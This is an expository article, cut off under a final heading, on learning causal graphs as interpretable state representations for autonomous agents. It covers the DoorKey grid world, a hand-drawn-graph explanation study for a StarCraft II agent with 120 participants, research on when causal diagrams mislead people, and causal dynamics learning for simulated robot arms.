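# Causal Discovery for Interpretable State Representations in Autonomous Agents

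## State variables, causal graphs and what has to be learned

Causal discovery means using data to work out which variables directly affect which others. The result is usually a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first directly changes the second. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) presents it mainly as a substitute for randomised trials, which often cost too much or raise ethical objections. Researchers who build autonomous agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) can also use it to make those agents easier to understand. An agent acts on an internal description of its situation, which in a modern system is usually a long list of numbers inside a neural network that nobody can read directly. If the description consisted instead of a few named variables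 and a graph of how they affect one another, a person overseeing the agent could check it.

Suppose a robot waits in front of an open door. An overseer who can read the robot's state description can check whether it records the door as shut, which would point to a fault in perception, or as open, which would point to another cause. The overseer can also follow the arrows in the causal graph to work out what else would change if the door closed.

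### An agent, a key and a door

DoorKey is a small grid world in which researchers test learning agents. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the same room as a key and has to pick up the key, open the door, and reach a green square.

At every step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes the observation as a 7 by 7 patch of tiles, with three numbers per tile (the kind of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked), plus the agent's direction and a line of text stating the task. The task uses five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which operates the door.

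The state is something different from the observation. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, define it as a description of the system at a particular point in time. The usual requirement, which they call the Markov assumption, is that the present state makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future:

Pr(Sᵗ⁺¹ | Sᵗ, Sᵗ⁻¹, …, S⁰) = Pr(Sᵗ⁺¹ | Sᵗ)

A single observation is often not enough. In a large grid the door can lie outside the 7-by-7 patch, and an agent that opened it ten steps ago has to remember doing so. An agent's state representation is the description on which it bases its predictions or actions. Each separate component is a state variable, which some papers call a "factor".

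Four state variables are enough for a slightly simplified DoorKey in which the agent can walk over the key: the agent's position P, its direction O, whether it holds the key K, and the condition of the door D. The walls and the starting place of the key stay put during a run, so they can count as constants. The rules of the world then split into four small rules. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give the general formula for such a factored Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions with the state broken into variables:

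T(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(sᵢ′ | pa(sᵢ′), a)

Here s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. T is the probability of getting from one to the other, and pa(sᵢ′) stands for the "parents" of variable i, meaning the present variables that matter for its next value. In the door world the parents are these:

- The next direction depends on the present direction.
- The next position depends on position, direction and the door, since a shut door blocks the way.
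- Whether the agent holds the key next depends on whether it holds it now, and on position and direction, since it has to face the key to pick it up.
- The next condition of the door depends on its present condition, the key, position and direction.

That makes 11 of 16 possible arrows. The five missing arrows matter just as much. For example, there is no arrow from the key to the direction, because holding a key does not turn the agent.

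A factored model can be much smaller than a full transition table. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with six variables, such as its location and whether it has coffee, which together allow 400 states. For one action, moving counterclockwise, the full table has 160,000 entries, while the factored model needs 66 numbers.

An arrow in a causal graph can be real even if its effect almost never appears in the data. In the version of DoorKey described in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the door-opening action has an effect only in the single state where the agent has the key and is correctly positioned in front of the door. An agent that moves at random can therefore produce a long record with hardly any evidence that opening the door depends on having the key.

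### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model specifies what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, which the probabilities in the transition formula alone do not. In Judea Pearl's definition, which Hasan and colleagues reproduce, the model has four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the modelled variables V; a function for each modelled variable; and a probability distribution over U. Each function computes its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and background variable, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). One variable directly causes another exactly when it appears in the other's function. For the door, this gives D′ ← f(D, K, P, O, a, u), where u might stand for a lock that jams once in a hundred tries.

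An intervention replaces the function of one or more variables, often with a constant, and leaves the other functions unchanged. Setting the door to open, written do(D = open), removes the arrows into the door and keeps the arrow from the door to the agent's position.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, consider two variables, A and B, that are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. If A causes B, then after setting B to 5, A still has mean 0 and variance 1. If B causes A, the same intervention gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, by the formula for conditional normal distributions. An experiment ought therefore to distinguish the two causal directions.

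Jørgensen and colleagues argue that an experiment might not be able to show that a causal model is wrong. In their example dialogue, one character gets B to 5 but finds A at 1. The other objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and accepts his attempt only once A keeps its old distribution. No experiment can contradict her model under that standard. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if an action counts as an intervention only when its effects match the model's own definition of one, then every causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experiment. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand, on other grounds, which real actions count as setting which variables.

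An agent's own actions are the obvious candidates for interventions, but they can be poor ones. The result of toggling the door, for example, still depends on the key and on where the agent stands. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) contains a cleaner case, a network of computers in which the administrator's action on one machine makes it work at the next step with probability one, whatever the condition of its neighbours. An experimenter who edits the simulator directly can likewise set the door's state regardless of the key and the agent's position.

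### Three graphs that fit the same data

Interventions matter because passive observation is often not enough to determine the direction of an arrow. Suppose the door world now has a faulty lock and a gap in the wall, and we have only snapshots of it without time stamps. Let A mean that the agent has the key, B that the door is open, and C that the agent is in the far room. A is true in half of the snapshots. B matches A (both true or both false) in 90% of them, and C matches B in 90%, independently of whether B matches A.

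Under the graph A→B→C, the probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Now turn the arrows round: C is true half the time, B matches C in 90% of cases and A matches B in 90%. The answer is again 0.405, and the other seven combinations agree as well. They also agree if B comes first and A and C each match it. Bayes's rule guarantees this for any numbers:

P(A) P(B|A) P(C|B) = P(C) P(B|C) P(A|B) = P(B) P(A|B) P(C|B)

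A (having the key) and C (being in the far room) agree in 82% of the snapshots, so either is a fair guide to the other. But among snapshots with the door open (B), the agent is in the far room 90% of the time whether or not it has the key. The graphs A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C all imply the same independences, so a conditional independence test, which checks whether two variables are still related with others held fixed, would give the same result for each.

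Graphs that share all their independences form a Markov equivalence class. Hasan and colleagues state that two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a pattern like A→B←C, in which two unlinked variables both point at a third. Colliders stand out because A and C are unrelated at first and become related once B is known. No statistical test on observations can single out one member of a class, even with infinite data, according to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025).

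There are two ways out, both of which *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) mentions. A researcher can assume something specific about the noise or the shape of the functions, or can intervene. If someone props the door open in every run, the three graphs give different predictions:

| Graph | Agent has the key | Agent is in the far room |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | 50% | 90% |
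| A←B←C | 90% | 50% |
| A←B→C | 90% | 90% |

Which graphs can be told apart depends on which variable is set. Handing the agent the key in every run would change B and C under A→B→C but neither under the other two graphs, so those two could not be told apart this way.

### What time order settles

An agent's records normally have time stamps, which removes much of the difficulty. Causes precede effects, so an arrow between a variable now and a variable one step later can only point forward. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that if no variable affects another within the same time step, a discovery program needs no separate phase for working out directions.

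The agent still has to work out which arrows exist. Some programs start with every possible link and delete a link when a conditional independence test finds no remaining relation between its two variables. Others search for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. The number of possible graphs grows so quickly with the number of variables that neither kind of program can try them all.

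Programs that rely on tests usually also assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not coincidence. Hasan and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in systems with deterministic relationships. Grid worlds have many such relationships. Suppose the state included both "the agent holds the key" and "the key is on the floor", which are opposites. With either one held fixed, the other cannot vary and so shows no relation to the door, and a program could delete the arrows from both variables to the door.

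Time stamps also don't rule out hidden common causes, because an unmeasured variable can affect two measured ones at different times, as *From Temporal to Contemporaneous Iterative Causal Discovery* (2023) observes. If a hidden timer makes the key vanish and shuts the door one step later, the key's disappearance comes first and perfectly predicts the shut door, but returning the key would not open it. Many methods assume that there are no hidden common causes. Castillo Mansilla and Ninad (2026), in *Learning Causal Structure of Time Series using Best Order Score Search*, do so explicitly by requiring the variables' noise terms to be independent of one another.

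Variables can also affect each other within a single step. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot may spill its coffee as it leaves the hallway, and may lose the mail whenever it loses the coffee. Both losses happen in the same step, so the graph needs an arrow between two variables at the same time. Coarse records create such arrows artificially, which is why Castillo Mansilla and Ninad allow for them. If a log of the door world kept only every twentieth step, picking up the key and opening the door could fall into the same interval. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, states that methods based on independence tests again recover these same-step links only up to a Markov equivalence class. The variables' past values sometimes help, as in Runge's example where a variable's dependence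 on its previous value determines a direction that would otherwise remain ambiguous.

When researchers know the true graph, usually because they built the environment, they can measure how far a learned graph is from it. The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance, which *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) defines as the number of arrows to delete, add or flip to turn one graph into the other. A learned door graph that lacks the arrow from key to door and has a false one from key to direction is at distance 2. The measure is crude for an overseer's purposes because it counts all errors equally, so missing the arrow from key to door, which the whole task depends on, counts the same as adding one false arrow elsewhere. The distance also means little without the size of the graph, since the same distance can be very poor for four variables and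 may be excellent for four hundred.

### Finding the variables, finding the arrows, choosing the names

So far we have taken P, O, K and D as given. A person must specify them or the program must learn them, and papers on "learning causal structure" differ a great deal in how much they leave to the program.

Causal discovery, in the strict sense, means learning the arrows between variables that people have already chosen. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that the gains from factored methods have depended on such hand-specified variables. Causal representation learning learns the variables themselves from raw data, and sometimes the graph as well. In the door world, that means deriving four quantities from the 147 numbers in the visible patch or from the pixels of an image. This can fail even with unlimited data because the variables may not be identifiable, meaning that several different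 sets of them would fit the data equally well.

A program could also learn variables that predict well but make the graph less useful to a reader. For example, it might learn a single "progress" variable that is 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has the key and 2 once the door is open. That is enough for many predictions, but the graph then has no arrow from key to door, which is probably the fact a person would most like to see in it.

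Even if a program isolates the condition of the door, stores it as variable 3 and finds the right arrows, a person still has to look at how variable 3 behaves and decide to call it "door open". That person can be wrong. A variable that actually tracks the brightness of one tile would be given the same name in every training run, but would stop matching that name once someone repainted the door. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that causal reasoning with a model seems intuitive once the variables have names from the real world. This calls for care, because a graph with sensible labels is just as easy to read when the labels are wrong.

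### What the graph is a graph of

Two correct graphs of the door world can differ because they may describe different things. The 11 arrows listed earlier describe what happens next in the environment, given the state and the agent's action. They stay the same with a different agent.

A graph of behaviour includes the agent's habits. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot moves counterclockwise unless it is in the office with coffee, when it stops and delivers the coffee. The graph of that routine has an arrow from "has coffee" to the robot's next location because of the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. Similarly, if an agent turns towards the door as soon as it has the key, the graph of its behaviour has an arrow from key to direction that the graph of the environment lacks. To explain an agent, researchers often fit a surrogate model to its behaviour,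 a simpler model that reproduces what the agent does but not necessarily how it does it.

A causal graph of the agent's behaviour may not describe its internal computation. A neural network might open the door reliably without keeping track of the key. If the key always took about eight steps to reach in training, counting steps would have worked nearly as well, and a graph of the behaviour in those runs could still show an arrow from key to direction. Removing the key in the simulator and watching whether the agent still turns towards the door tests the behaviour graph. Testing a claim about the computation requires intervening inside the network, by changing the values that supposedly represent the key while leaving the world as it is, and then checking whether the agent still turns.

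## A StarCraft II agent explained with a hand-drawn graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to explain a learning agent with a causal graph. People chose a short list of named variables and drew the graph by hand. A program learned only the equations for the arrows, which describe how much one variable changes another. The researchers then tested whether the explanations helped 120 participants predict what the agent would do.

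The agent plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. It learned by trial and error which actions earn reward, without learning a model of how the game works, an approach called model-free reinforcement learning. Explaining its actions in terms of cause and effect therefore required a separate causal model.

### Nine variables and four actions

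Madumal and colleagues cut the game down to four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. The nine state variables are:

- the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S) and barracks (B)
- the number, health and location of the agent's own units (Aₙ, Aₕ, Aₗ)
- the enemy's location (E)
- the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed (Dᵤ, D_b)

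Their action influence model is a structural causal model in which every arrow is labeled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. A variable can therefore have several equations, one for each action (or set of actions) that affects it. For example, the number of units depends on the numbers of depots and barracks only when the agent trains a unit. Variables with no outgoing arrows, here Dᵤ and D_b, count as the rewards.

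To learn the equations, the program stores every step of play as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws records at random and fits a regression. A record in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. The arrows never change, so the program cannot add one that the person drawing the graph forgot.

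The researchers first checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program predicts each variable's next value, finds the one that differs most from the present value, and picks the action on that variable's arrow. With linear regression, this was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle well.

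### One "why" and one "why not"

Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and somebody asks why. The program finds the answer by walking along the graph:

1. The arrow labelled "build supply depot" points to the number of depots (S = 1), which gives the immediate reason for the action.
2. From there an arrow leads to the number of the agent's own units (Aₙ = 22).
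3. From the units, arrows lead to destroyed units (Dᵤ = 10) and destroyed buildings (D_b = 7). Nothing leads out of these, so they are the goal.

The chain means that the agent adds depots so that it can have more units, and adds units so that it can destroy more of the enemy. The program would cut a longer chain to its first and last links to avoid overwhelming the reader, but this one is short enough to keep whole.

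Now suppose the person asks why the agent did not build a barracks instead:

1. The program traces the chain for the rejected action, which runs from barracks to units to destroyed units and buildings.
2. It works out a state in which building a barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example this state has 3 depots instead of 1 and is otherwise the same.
3. It compares the two states and keeps only what differs, S = 1 against S = 3.
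4. It fills in a sentence template. The answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The finished sentence doesn't mention that the agent has one depot and would need three before a barracks made sense, which is probably the most useful part. The source of the number three is also unclear. The paper's formal definition keeps the causes of the rejected action at their present values and simulates that action's effects, but the number of depots is not an effect of building a barracks. Elsewhere the paper mentions an "optimal" number of depots, which readers have to take on trust.

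Both answers describe the game more than the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up, points out that the equations model the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. An agent that built depots because of a quirk of its training would get the same sensible explanation. The follow-up therefore adds a surrogate model, a small decision tree fitted to the agent's recorded choices. The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations did in all six test environments. The gap was small in StarCraft II (97.4% against 94.7%) and large in a task where a car must climb a hill (88.7% against 69.7%).

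### The experiment with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly among four conditions. One group watched the agent play and got no explanations. A second got "relevant variable" explanations, an older kind which identify only a variable that an action is likely to increase. The other two got causal explanations, either the version described above or a more detailed one that added smaller "atomic" actions to the graph. Participants rated their own StarCraft II experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average.

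Participants first learned to tell the agent's actions apart, and only those who passed a check continued. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. In the causal conditions, each answer was a sentence with a picture of the relevant part of the graph.

The main test was prediction. Participants watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next, with "I don't know" as one of the options. Four clips could be explained with a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour that they could work out by combining chains. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, so somebody who never committed to an answer would score 8 out of 16. The researchers also rescored the test with no points for "I don't know", which gives the number of correct answers:

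| Explanation | Mean score (of 16) | Correct predictions (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |

An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the groups (p = 0.003). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of pairs, participants given causal explanations scored on average 2.4 points higher than those given no explanation (confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3, p = 0.006) and 2.0 points higher than those given relevant-variable explanations (0.1 to 3.8, p = 0.034). Participants given the detailed causal version did not score significantly higher than either of those groups (p = 0.097 and p = 0.316). Participants did slightly worse on new behaviour than on familiar chains, and their scores did not correlate with their experience of the game.

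I would call this a real but modest gain, a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight.

After each clip, participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Causal explanations scored between 0.7 and 1.0 points higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Although the causal group predicted best, its rating for feeling that it understood was only 0.4 points higher, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.316). Compared with no explanation, causal explanations scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail (p = 0.039).

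In a final questionnaire, participants judged whether the agent inspired confidence and seemed predictable, reliable and safe. None of these trust measures differed significantly between conditions. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. This null result is not obviously bad for oversight, since an explanation that made people trust a weak player would be harmful.

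The benefit also depended on the task. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a second experiment, with 90 people and three StarCraft II scenarios. Each person saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. In the battle scenario, causal explanations raised correct predictions from 38% to 53% (p = 0.019). The increases were not significant in a rescue mission (62% to 71%, p = 0.13) or in a building task where participants had to choose their own moves to help the agent (46% to 50%, p = 0.52). Explanations that also named the later action made possible by the present one (training marines enables an attack, for instance) raised the building task result to 81%.

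### What this can show about learned graphs

The experiment suggests what a learned graph might achieve if the learning went perfectly. Participants saw parts of a graph whose nine variables had ordinary names and whose arrows the researchers believed were correct. A learned graph may lack some arrows, contain false ones, or connect variables that nobody has named. No participant saw a wrong graph, so we can't tell whether people would notice an error or how badly it would mislead them.

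The causal groups always received both the picture of the graph and the sentence next to it, so the design also cannot separate their effects. Predicting an agent's next move is a different task from finding a fault in its state representation, which the overseer of a robot at a door would need to do.

The method's developers saw the hand-drawn graph as its weak point. The follow-up acknowledges that drawing one may become infeasible in larger domains, and Madumal (2020), in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leaves learning the causal structure to future work. Later researchers replaced the drawn graph with a learned one, and the work on one such system, CausalXRL, includes a study of experts.

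It is hard to estimate how often researchers now test such explanations on people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it, but not by whether the explanation was tested on people. The survey counts 54 works with "inherently understandable" policies and 34 with surrogate models of policies, but a policy gets into the first group because of its form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. The follow-up to the StarCraft II study names two of the surveyed papers, one on decision trees and one on policy graphs, as lacking experiments with people.

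### When a causal diagram makes decisions worse

A correct and readable causal diagram can still make people's decisions worse. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose among four answers to everyday problems, with or without a small causal diagram. The researchers chose the correct answer based on the causal relationships in the diagram and standard guidance.

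In the first experiment, 1,718 people chose a way for a student to avoid gaining weight at college. Without any added information, 88.8% chose the right answer, a healthy diet. Only 80.1% did when given a diagram of what affects body weight (p < 0.0001), and 82.7% did when given a text with the same content. With the diagram, the share choosing a 30-minute walk every weekend rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share choosing to avoid friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram showed exercise and social life as influences on weight, which may have made these weaker options seem more plausible.

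The second experiment used a problem unfamiliar to most people: what a man with type 2 diabetes should do about a fast-food dinner with friends. The diagram helped participants who did not have the disease. Those who had it seemed to do worse, but there were only 23 of them and the drop was not significant. A later experiment with 586 people added a question about reducing risk in retirement savings. Causal information lowered accuracy on that question whether or not people had experience with retirement plans.

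| Problem | No extra information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Diabetes, participants without it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, participants with it | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Retirement savings (diagram or text) | 70.3% | 58.0% |

Zheng and colleagues repeated the first two problems with 1,000 new recruits. The accuracy results held up, and confidence moved in the same directions. The diagram reduced the share who felt very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%. Among people without diabetes, it raised that share from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question. The benefit for novices is less certain than it looks, though, because on a different diabetes question in the last experiment, the diagram raised their accuracy only from 68.9% to 74.7%, which was not statistically significant.

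The participants could read causal diagrams well. With a diagram, they were right 81.0% of the time on invented problems about conveyor belts, robots that make music and aliens that plant thoughts in one another's minds, compared with 65.2% on the real-world questions. They reached 92.0% on the simplest invented structure, in which two switches speed up one belt. Their difficulty with the real-world questions seems to come from combining a diagram with what they already believe.

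In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked into this by asking 337 people to explain their choices on health and finance questions. Accuracy again fell, from 61.6% with no information to 50.1% with a diagram. People drew on their own preferences, guesses about side effects and views on what is easy to do. Those who said they had relied only on the information provided were more often right when it came as a diagram. When it came as text, people whose beliefs partly matched it were more often wrong, which fits the idea that information is hard to reconcile with beliefs that only partly match it. However, the study was exploratory and did not measure whether people's prior beliefs were true.

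### Showing only the relevant part

The size of the diagram matters too. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, compared large diagrams with small ones reduced to the causes relevant to the decision. On questions about body weight, 263 participants averaged 68.3% with no diagram, 68.1% with the large one and 84.1% with the small one. In a second experiment, with 300 people and 12 topics from income tax to buying a house, the corresponding averages were 59.0%, 60.4% and 72.5%. The large diagrams in that experiment had only 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows, so a graph that a computer scientist would consider small can still be too large to help a lay reader.

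Colouring the relevant path can also help, without cutting the diagram down. When Kleinberg and Marsh coloured that path orange in the large diagrams for the 12 topics, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 81.1%.

These findings help reconcile the two sets of results. The StarCraft II participants mostly had little experience of the game, so they were more like people without diabetes reading about diabetes than people thinking about their own weight. They also saw only the part of the graph relevant to their question. They were predicting the agent's choices, so they had less reason to weigh the graph against their own preferences. Without explanations, they got only about half of the predictions right, so they had more room to improve than people answering the weight question, nearly nine in ten of whom already knew the answer.

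This explanation was made after the fact, since no experiment here varied familiarity and graph size for the same agent. If it is right, the gain from the StarCraft II study may not carry over to overseers who know their field well. For example, a doctor supervising a medical agent would have strong beliefs that a simplified graph could partly contradict.

The advice to show only what is relevant is also hard to follow when nobody knows the answer in advance. Kleinberg and Marsh knew the best answer to each question and cut or coloured the diagram to fit it, so the small diagrams were partly hints. An overseer looking for an unknown fault has nobody who can prepare the diagram that way. The StarCraft II program can select a path automatically by following the arrows from the action the person asks about. But somebody drew those arrows, and if the fault lies in a variable they left out, the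 path will not include it.

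## Simulated robots that learn a graph and use it to choose their state variables

If people supply the variables, a program can learn the causal arrows between them from an agent's own experience. The agent can then use the resulting graph to decide which variables belong in its state or to practise in simulation.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced causal dynamics learning, an early method of this kind, in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*. They designed it to fix a weakness of "dense" models, which predict each variable from all the others. For example, if a door and a wall clock happened to vary together in a robot's training data, a dense model may rely on the clock to predict the door. Its predictions can then fail at an hour that was absent from training.

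### Testing a single arrow

To decide whether variable i affects variable j, the program makes two predictions of j's next value. One uses the action and every present variable, and the other leaves out i. The average gap between them is the conditional mutual information:

CMIᵢⱼ = E[ log p(sⱼ′ | s, a) − log p(sⱼ′ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

If i adds no information, the two predictions agree and the CMI is zero. Learned predictions are never perfect, so the program draws an arrow only when the CMI reaches a threshold ε.

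One test per pair is enough if faithfulness and the Markov assumption hold, the state is fully observed, and each variable affects its own next value. The variables must also not affect one another within the same step, and their next values must be independent of one another given the current state and action. Redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles and the position of its hand, again cause problems.

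Wang and colleagues use one network to predict each variable, so d variables need only d networks, compared with about d² for testing every pair separately. Each network turns every input into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number at each position across the lists. To leave out a variable, the program sets its numbers to minus infinity, so they are never kept.

### A hand, two blocks and a marker

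In a hypothetical example, a robot hand shares a track of cells with a movable block, a fixed block, and a marker that drifts at random and touches nothing. Each action moves the hand one cell left or right, pushing the movable block if it is in the way.

The program can miss the fixed block's effect on the movable one if the records contain too few pushes. Suppose the hand pushes the movable block in half of the records, and the fixed block occupies the next cell in a tenth of those pushes. Given the fixed block's position, the program can predict the result of every push with certainty. Without it, the program can only give a 90% chance that the movable block will move, and its average log loss is 0.325 per push in natural-log units. The CMI is 0.5 × 0.325 = 0.163, far above a threshold of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues use in some environments. But if the hand pushes the block in only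 2% of the records, the CMI falls to 0.0065 and the program omits the arrow, although the physics is the same.

Once it has the graph, the program sorts the variables into three types:

- Controllable variables are those that the action can change, directly or through other variables. Here they are the positions of the hand and the movable block.
- Action-relevant variables are beyond the agent's control but influence something controllable. The fixed block is one, because it can stop the hand and the movable block.
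- Action-irrelevant variables are the rest, in this case the marker.

The agent drops the marker from its state. To choose an action, it tries out many action sequences in the reduced model and takes the first step of the best one.

This sorting can be correct even when the graph has mistakes. A correct arrow from the fixed block to the hand keeps the fixed block in the state even if the arrow to the movable block is missing. But if the program misses both arrows, the fixed block drops out of the state, and the agent will plan pushes straight through it. A false arrow from the marker to the hand would put the marker back in the state.

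The sorting does not use the reward, so the same reduced state works for many tasks. It fails when a task depends on a variable that was classified as irrelevant, such as opening door A only when the clock shows one. The reduced state also keeps more variables than most tasks need. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many tasks require control of only one or a few variables, and derives a smaller state for each task.

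### What the simulated arm learned

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm at a table with three cubes. The arm can move the red cube but not the green one, which is fixed, or the blue one, which moves at random. Three markers drift as distractions. The state has 23 numbers, such as the coordinates of the hand and of each cube. With the action included as another possible cause, the graph has 552 possible arrows. A correct graph would let the agent drop the nine marker coordinates and keep the other 14 numbers.

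The learned graph was correct on 90.2% of the possible arrows, compared with 84.4% for a rival method that penalises extra inputs. Most possible arrows do not exist, so even an empty graph would have scored about 76%. Of the arrows the program drew, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. Together with the 90.2% accuracy, these figures imply that it found about 83 of roughly 135 real arrows.

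Most of the missing arrows concern contact. The program correctly identified the hand, the gripper and the red cube as controllable, but found only some of the ways the green and blue cubes can block them. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to how rarely the arm touched those cubes. They also chose the final threshold by comparing the learned graphs with the true one, which is impossible for a robot whose true graph is unknown.

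Better exploration helped only a little. Wang and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching situations in which the dense model predicted better than the causal one, a sign that the causal graph might be missing an arrow. This reward gave the 90.2%, compared with 89.1% when the agent picked its skills at random and 88.9% with an ordinary curiosity reward, which rewards surprising outcomes. The agent with the curiosity reward kept moving the red cube, because a moving cube is hard to predict, and neglected the other two. Even here, the agent relied heavily on people, who supplied the skills it explored with, such as grasping, lifting and pushing.

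The incomplete graph was still useful. When the researchers moved the markers to positions outside the training data, the dense models' predictions became much worse. The causal model's predictions stayed accurate in two of three runs and became slightly worse in the third, where the program had wrongly linked a marker to something else. The agent also learned to lift the red cube and to stack it on the green one from less experience than agents with dense models, but its advantage was less clear when it only had to reach a point.

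In a second environment, ten objects change colour according to a hidden graph, and the program got between 99.1% and 100% of the arrows right. But even a perfectly learned graph may not show a person how the objects affect one another, because when the agent recolours an object, the change spreads to all its descendants within the same step. Wang and colleagues note that the old colour of an object's only parent therefore doesn't help predict the object's new colour. If the objects form a chain, the correct graph from one step to the next has arrows from the action to every colour but none between different objects' colours, so a person can't see the chain in it.

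### A graph that explains the agent and helps train it

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) set out to replace the hand-drawn graph behind the StarCraft II explanations with a learned one. Their program runs a conditional independence test for each possible arrow, holding all other current variables and actions fixed. The computation these tests require rises steeply with the number of variables.

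The graph from this step covers all actions at once, but an explanation of "build a barracks" should mention only what matters for that action. Yu and colleagues therefore use attention, a technique for weighting a neural network's inputs. For each predicted variable, the network gives every parent a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on the action. If a parent's weight is above a threshold, the arrow from that parent to the variable is active for that action. The result has the same form as Madumal and colleagues' action influence model, with a different set of arrows for each action.

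Independence tests and attention worked better together than either did alone. In a small artificial environment full of misleading correlations, the combination recovered 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies, compared with 97.0% for separate independence tests on each action, which had less data per test, and 90.0% for attention without any tests. In StarCraft II, attention alone gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of supply depots, because the agent kept building depots as the game went on and the two rose together. The independence tests removed that arrow from the graph.

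Explanations again follow the arrows to a reward, but the program now also simulates the next few steps. In one example, the agent builds supply depots, and their number rises from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then rises from 1 to 6, and after four steps the agent has 6 marines, each worth one point.

The game's interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues picked six: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. The learned graph reflected several of the game's rules, for example that barracks produce marines. It had no arrow from workers to money, although workers bring in money. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the data, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers.

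A similar gap appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the program found no causes for the craft coming to rest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of opportunities in the data, but also conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a missing arrow can mean either that there is no effect or that there was too little evidence to detect one.

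Agents that trained in the model learned faster than agents without one in two of four tasks and reached higher scores in StarCraft II. Their results were consistently close to those of agents with dense models, so the sparser graph caused little loss in performance, at least in tasks with four to seven state variables.

Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful to the agent's intention when the same model is used to train the agent and to explain it. I think this is only partly right. The policy is still a separate neural network, so the reasons for its actions may differ from those in the graph, as with the hand-drawn graph. Yu and colleagues also did not test whether their explanations helped anyone. Wang and colleagues' agent depends more directly on its graph because it plans with the reduced model. It cannot react to a marker that is not in its state, which gives an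 overseer stronger assurance than an explanation after the fact.

### Why one fixed graph is often too coarse

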